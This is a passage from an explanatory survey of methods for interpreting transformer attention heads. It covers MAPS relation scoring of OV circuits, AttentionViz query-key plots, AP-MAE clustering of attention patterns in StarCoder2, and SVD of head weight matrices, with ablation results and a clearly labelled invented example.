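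This example uses invented numbers. The residual stream has two entries, and the head's OV matrix turns a vector (*a*, *b*) into (*b*, 2*a*). The columns of *U* are (−1, 2) for "Paris", (2, 0) for "Cairo" and (1, 1) for "bread".

| Key token | Embedding | After the OV matrix | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Cairo" | Score for "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
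| Egypt | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In each row, the country's capital has the highest score, so this head appears to map countries to capitals. If every entry of the OV matrix had the opposite sign, the capitals would have the lowest scores, and MAPS would classify the head as suppressing capitals.

A real table is far too large to read. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries for each head. Elhelo and Geva therefore test it against lists of word pairs. If *D_R* is the list for a relation *R*, the head's score is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the top *k* entries in the first word's row:

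$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \text{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

The invented head scores 1 even with *k* = 1, because both capitals rank first. For most relations, Elhelo and Geva used *k* = 10, or 25 for the Llama-3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary includes more ways to write the same word. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. In all but the largest model, they also passed the embeddings through the first layer of neurons before multiplying.

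### What MAPS found

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The relations covered knowledge (country to capital), grammar (adjective to comparative), simple operations on text (word to first letter) and translation. They left out a relation if a model's tokenizer kept too few of its pairs as single tokens.

In GPT-2 xl, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed the 15% threshold for implementing at least one relation. To see how many would pass this low threshold by chance, Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV matrices with random ones that had the same mean and spread. Only five of the random matrices passed in GPT-2 xl, and none did in the other models.

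The other 950 heads may still have functions. MAPS can only find relations that someone thought to put on its list, so it doesn't fully resolve Elhelo and Geva's own first objection.

Many of the classified heads had several functions. In GPT-2 xl, 38% implemented relations from more than one of the four categories, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. These figures aren't comparable with Kissane and colleagues' estimate of 90% for GPT-2 small, because they exclude heads whose relations all fall within one category and don't count functions outside the list.

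MAPS also recovered heads that earlier studies had found. In GPT-2 small, it classified all three name movers from the task with John and Mary as copying names, and both negative name movers as suppressing them. It found 21 more name-copying heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified six of these as backups, along with two other backup heads that MAPS missed.

### Checking the table against the model's behaviour

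Elhelo and Geva compared the table's predictions with what the heads actually write. They gave the models short prompts such as "This is a document about England", took each head's output at the last word, and checked whether it promoted "London". This gave every head a second score, based on its behaviour.

They first forced each head to attend only to the last word. In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores then correlated at between 0.71 and 0.95 across heads for most relations. This comparison mainly tests whether a word's embedding is a good substitute for the vector the head reads in the middle of the model. When the heads could attend freely, the correlation for country to capital stayed at 0.85. For word to last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36. In Pythia 12B, the correlation for copying names fell from 0.86 to 0.57.

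They also tested whether the model needs these heads. For each relation, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the end of prompts such as "The capital of France is". The table shows the accuracy of Pythia 12B, with the same number of random heads removed for comparison. The last column gives its average accuracy on tasks that use other relations, before and after removing the relation's own heads.

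| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without these heads | Without random heads | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Word to first letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |

The result for capitals is very specific, since the model lost that ability and kept the others. The result for comparatives is less specific, because performance on the other tasks fell too. Elhelo and Geva also removed many heads below the 15% threshold. MAPS had classified only 31 heads as mapping countries to capitals, but they removed 75. The ranking of heads is therefore informative, but the test doesn't show that 15% is the right threshold.

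The effects were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing 54 heads that scored for English-to-Spanish translation raised accuracy from 0.94 to 0.97. Those heads may be unnecessary on these prompts, or other heads may have compensated.

### What the table leaves out

MAPS uses only the OV circuit, so it shows what a head would write if it attended to a word, but not when it attends there. For example, MAPS gives head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small a score of 0.88 for copying names, but the head's measured score depended on the prompt. It was 0.92 on a list that repeats names, such as "John->John; Donna->Donna", but only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name.

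For the same reason, MAPS can't find same-set suppression, in which a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities. Elhelo and Geva suggest adapting the method to the QK circuit. McDougall and colleagues did something similar for L10H7, whose queries and keys are easy to express as tokens.

Even for the OV circuit, MAPS assumes that the vector at a position is still close to the embedding of the token there. This fails when the vector has picked up information from other tokens, as when the vector at "a" carried information about Zambia. The last step also assumes that the head's output can be read through *U*. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the main limitation of reading internal vectors this way is that they may not be in the same space as the output vocabulary. This is a particular problem in early layers, whose outputs are often used by later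 layers instead of for the prediction. MAPS found most of its heads in the middle and upper layers. MAPS also can't express functions that depend on position, such as attending to the previous token, or meanings that take several tokens, such as idioms.

### Finding relations without a list

To find functions that aren't on a list, Elhelo and Geva looked for the tokens that each head's OV matrix stretches most:

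$$\sigma_t = \frac{\|e_t W^{OV}\|}{\|e_t\|}$$

In the invented example, σ is 2 for "France" and 1 for "Egypt". For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, the researchers took the 30 tokens with the highest σ and the five highest-scoring next tokens for each, then asked GPT-4o to find a pattern in them. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps weeks to months, months to years and years to decades.

GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the heads. Five graduate students checked 272 of all the heads, and in 80% of cases they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern the students couldn't see. If the same error rates apply to all the heads, only about 47% have a visible pattern.

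The 30 listed tokens are also strongest examples, drawn from the vocabulary instead of a corpus, so tokens that show one behaviour can still fill the list and leave out those that show another. But the vocabulary is finite, so a program can calculate σ for every token and sample from the whole range of values without a corpus.

### Plotting queries and keys from many texts

Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) built an earlier tool, *AttentionViz*, that shows a head's behaviour on a random sample of text without ranking the examples. They ran BERT and GPT-2 small on 200 random sentences and plotted all of each head's queries and keys together. Each point is one token's query or key, and queries should lie close to the keys they attend to. The tool displays the plots for all 144 heads side by side.

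Queries and keys often formed two separate clouds, which made them hard to compare. Yeh and colleagues moved the clouds together by adding the same vector *v* to every key. For each query *q*, this adds the same amount, *q · v*, to every dot product, so the attention weights don't change. Yeh and colleagues also multiplied all the queries by a constant and divided all the keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged. After these adjustments, the distance between a query and a key had an average rank correlation with their dot product of −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, so closeness is a fairly good guide to the attention score.

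Some behaviours were easy to see from the shapes of the plots. The points for several heads in layer 3 of BERT formed spirals, and colouring them by position showed that tokens in these heads attend to the token after them. In heads where queries and keys overlapped, tokens usually attended to themselves or to other copies of the same token. The plots also showed that many early heads in GPT-2, oddly, have much shorter queries than keys, or the reverse.

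To draw a plot, AttentionViz has to reduce 64 dimensions to two or three, which distorts distances. One researcher who tried it asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The tool also leaves out value vectors. Its 200 sentences contain only about 5,000 query tokens, so a behaviour that occurs at one token in 10,000 would probably not appear.

### Attention patterns as images

Katzy and colleagues used far more data and used a program to find the shapes. They object that most studies of heads either rely on narrow, handmade prompts or have someone inspect patterns by eye, which doesn't scale. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, on Java files that weren't in its training data. A parser can find thousands of places in such files that pose the same kind of task, such as closing a bracket.

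Every input had 256 tokens, so each attention pattern is a 256 by 256 grid, which a program can treat as a greyscale image. Katzy and colleagues trained an image model called AP-MAE to fill in missing parts of these images:

1. Take the logarithm of the attention weights. Otherwise the few tokens that receive most of the attention dominate the image, and the model fails to learn the rest.
2. Cut the image into squares of 32 by 32 cells, leaving out the empty half above the diagonal.
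3. Hide half of the squares and train the model to reconstruct them.

To reconstruct a hidden square, the model has to learn which shapes usually occur together. Katzy and colleagues trained it on 72 million attention patterns, all from correct completions. It also worked fairly well on StarCoder2 models it hadn't been trained on, since attention patterns have the same format in every model.

Katzy and colleagues then used AP-MAE to summarise each pattern as 512 numbers and grouped similar patterns separately for each head. They used about 110,000 patterns per head, from nine coding tasks, randomly chosen places in code, and inputs made of random tokens. The groups included diagonal stripes, vertical lines, mixtures of the two, and nested squares that they hadn't seen described before. The squares didn't appear on random tokens, which suggests that they reflect something in the code.

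The images don't include the tokens, so the shape of a pattern is rarely enough to tell what a head does. Katzy and colleagues compare one diagonal pattern to an induction head, but the attention in that pattern is strongest on the few preceding tokens, and a head that just attends to nearby tokens would also produce this. The number of groups is also a poor measure of how many functions a head has, because AP-MAE can put the same motif in separate groups when it appears at two different sizes.

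### Predicting and changing completions

Katzy and colleagues tested whether the groups contain useful information by using them to predict whether a completion was correct. For each task, they trained a classifier whose only input was the group each head's pattern belonged to. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 55% to 70% and was highest for the task of predicting the end of a line. For variable names and text strings, it was below 60%, about the same as for randomly chosen places in the code.

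They then set the outputs of the heads that most influenced the classifier to zero and tested the model on 1,000 completions it had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. At best, the 15-billion-parameter model gained 271 correct completions at line ends, or 13.6% of the 2,000. The largest gain for text strings was 112 completions, in the smallest model.

The 13.6% is the best result for one task, on a test where the model was wrong half the time. In ordinary use, the model makes fewer errors, so the intervention has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones it could spoil. Suppose it corrected 400 of the 1,000 wrong completions in the test and spoiled 129 of the 1,000 right ones, for the same net gain of 271. If the model were normally right 80% of the time, the intervention would, at those rates, correct 8% of all completions and spoil 10.3%, slightly lowering accuracy.

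Removing more heads made performance collapse. The 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, got every completion at line ends wrong after losing either 400 heads whose patterns predicted correct completions or 200 whose patterns predicted errors. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline, so the classifier had picked out heads that matter. But it hadn't separated helpful heads from harmful ones, because removing a few from either group could improve the results. Katzy and colleagues suggest that the removed heads had been competing with others to determine the answer, but they didn't test this. They present AP-MAE as a way to choose which heads to study in detail, and say that it finds patterns without explaining them.

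### Naming and checking still require texts

Researchers who read strongest examples can reply that these methods still depend on examples. To find out what the nested squares mean, someone has to look at the code that produced them. MAPS can name a function without any text if the function fits a list of word pairs, but Elhelo and Geva still needed prompts to show that heads behave as the table predicts. The result for head 11 in layer 8 depended heavily on the prompt.

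Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They criticise earlier work for naming heads after their attention on selected inputs, and instead apply singular value decomposition to each head's QK and OV matrices. This splits each matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by strength. In the QK circuit, each pair links a direction at the query token with one at the key token. The method gives a set of directions for every head without a corpus, and it covers the QK circuit, which MAPS leaves out.

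The directions have no names, so Cho and colleagues describe them with the same automated procedure used for sparse autoencoder features, in which a language model reads the texts that activate a direction most strongly. The descriptions therefore still depend on strongest examples, even though the weights determine which directions to study.
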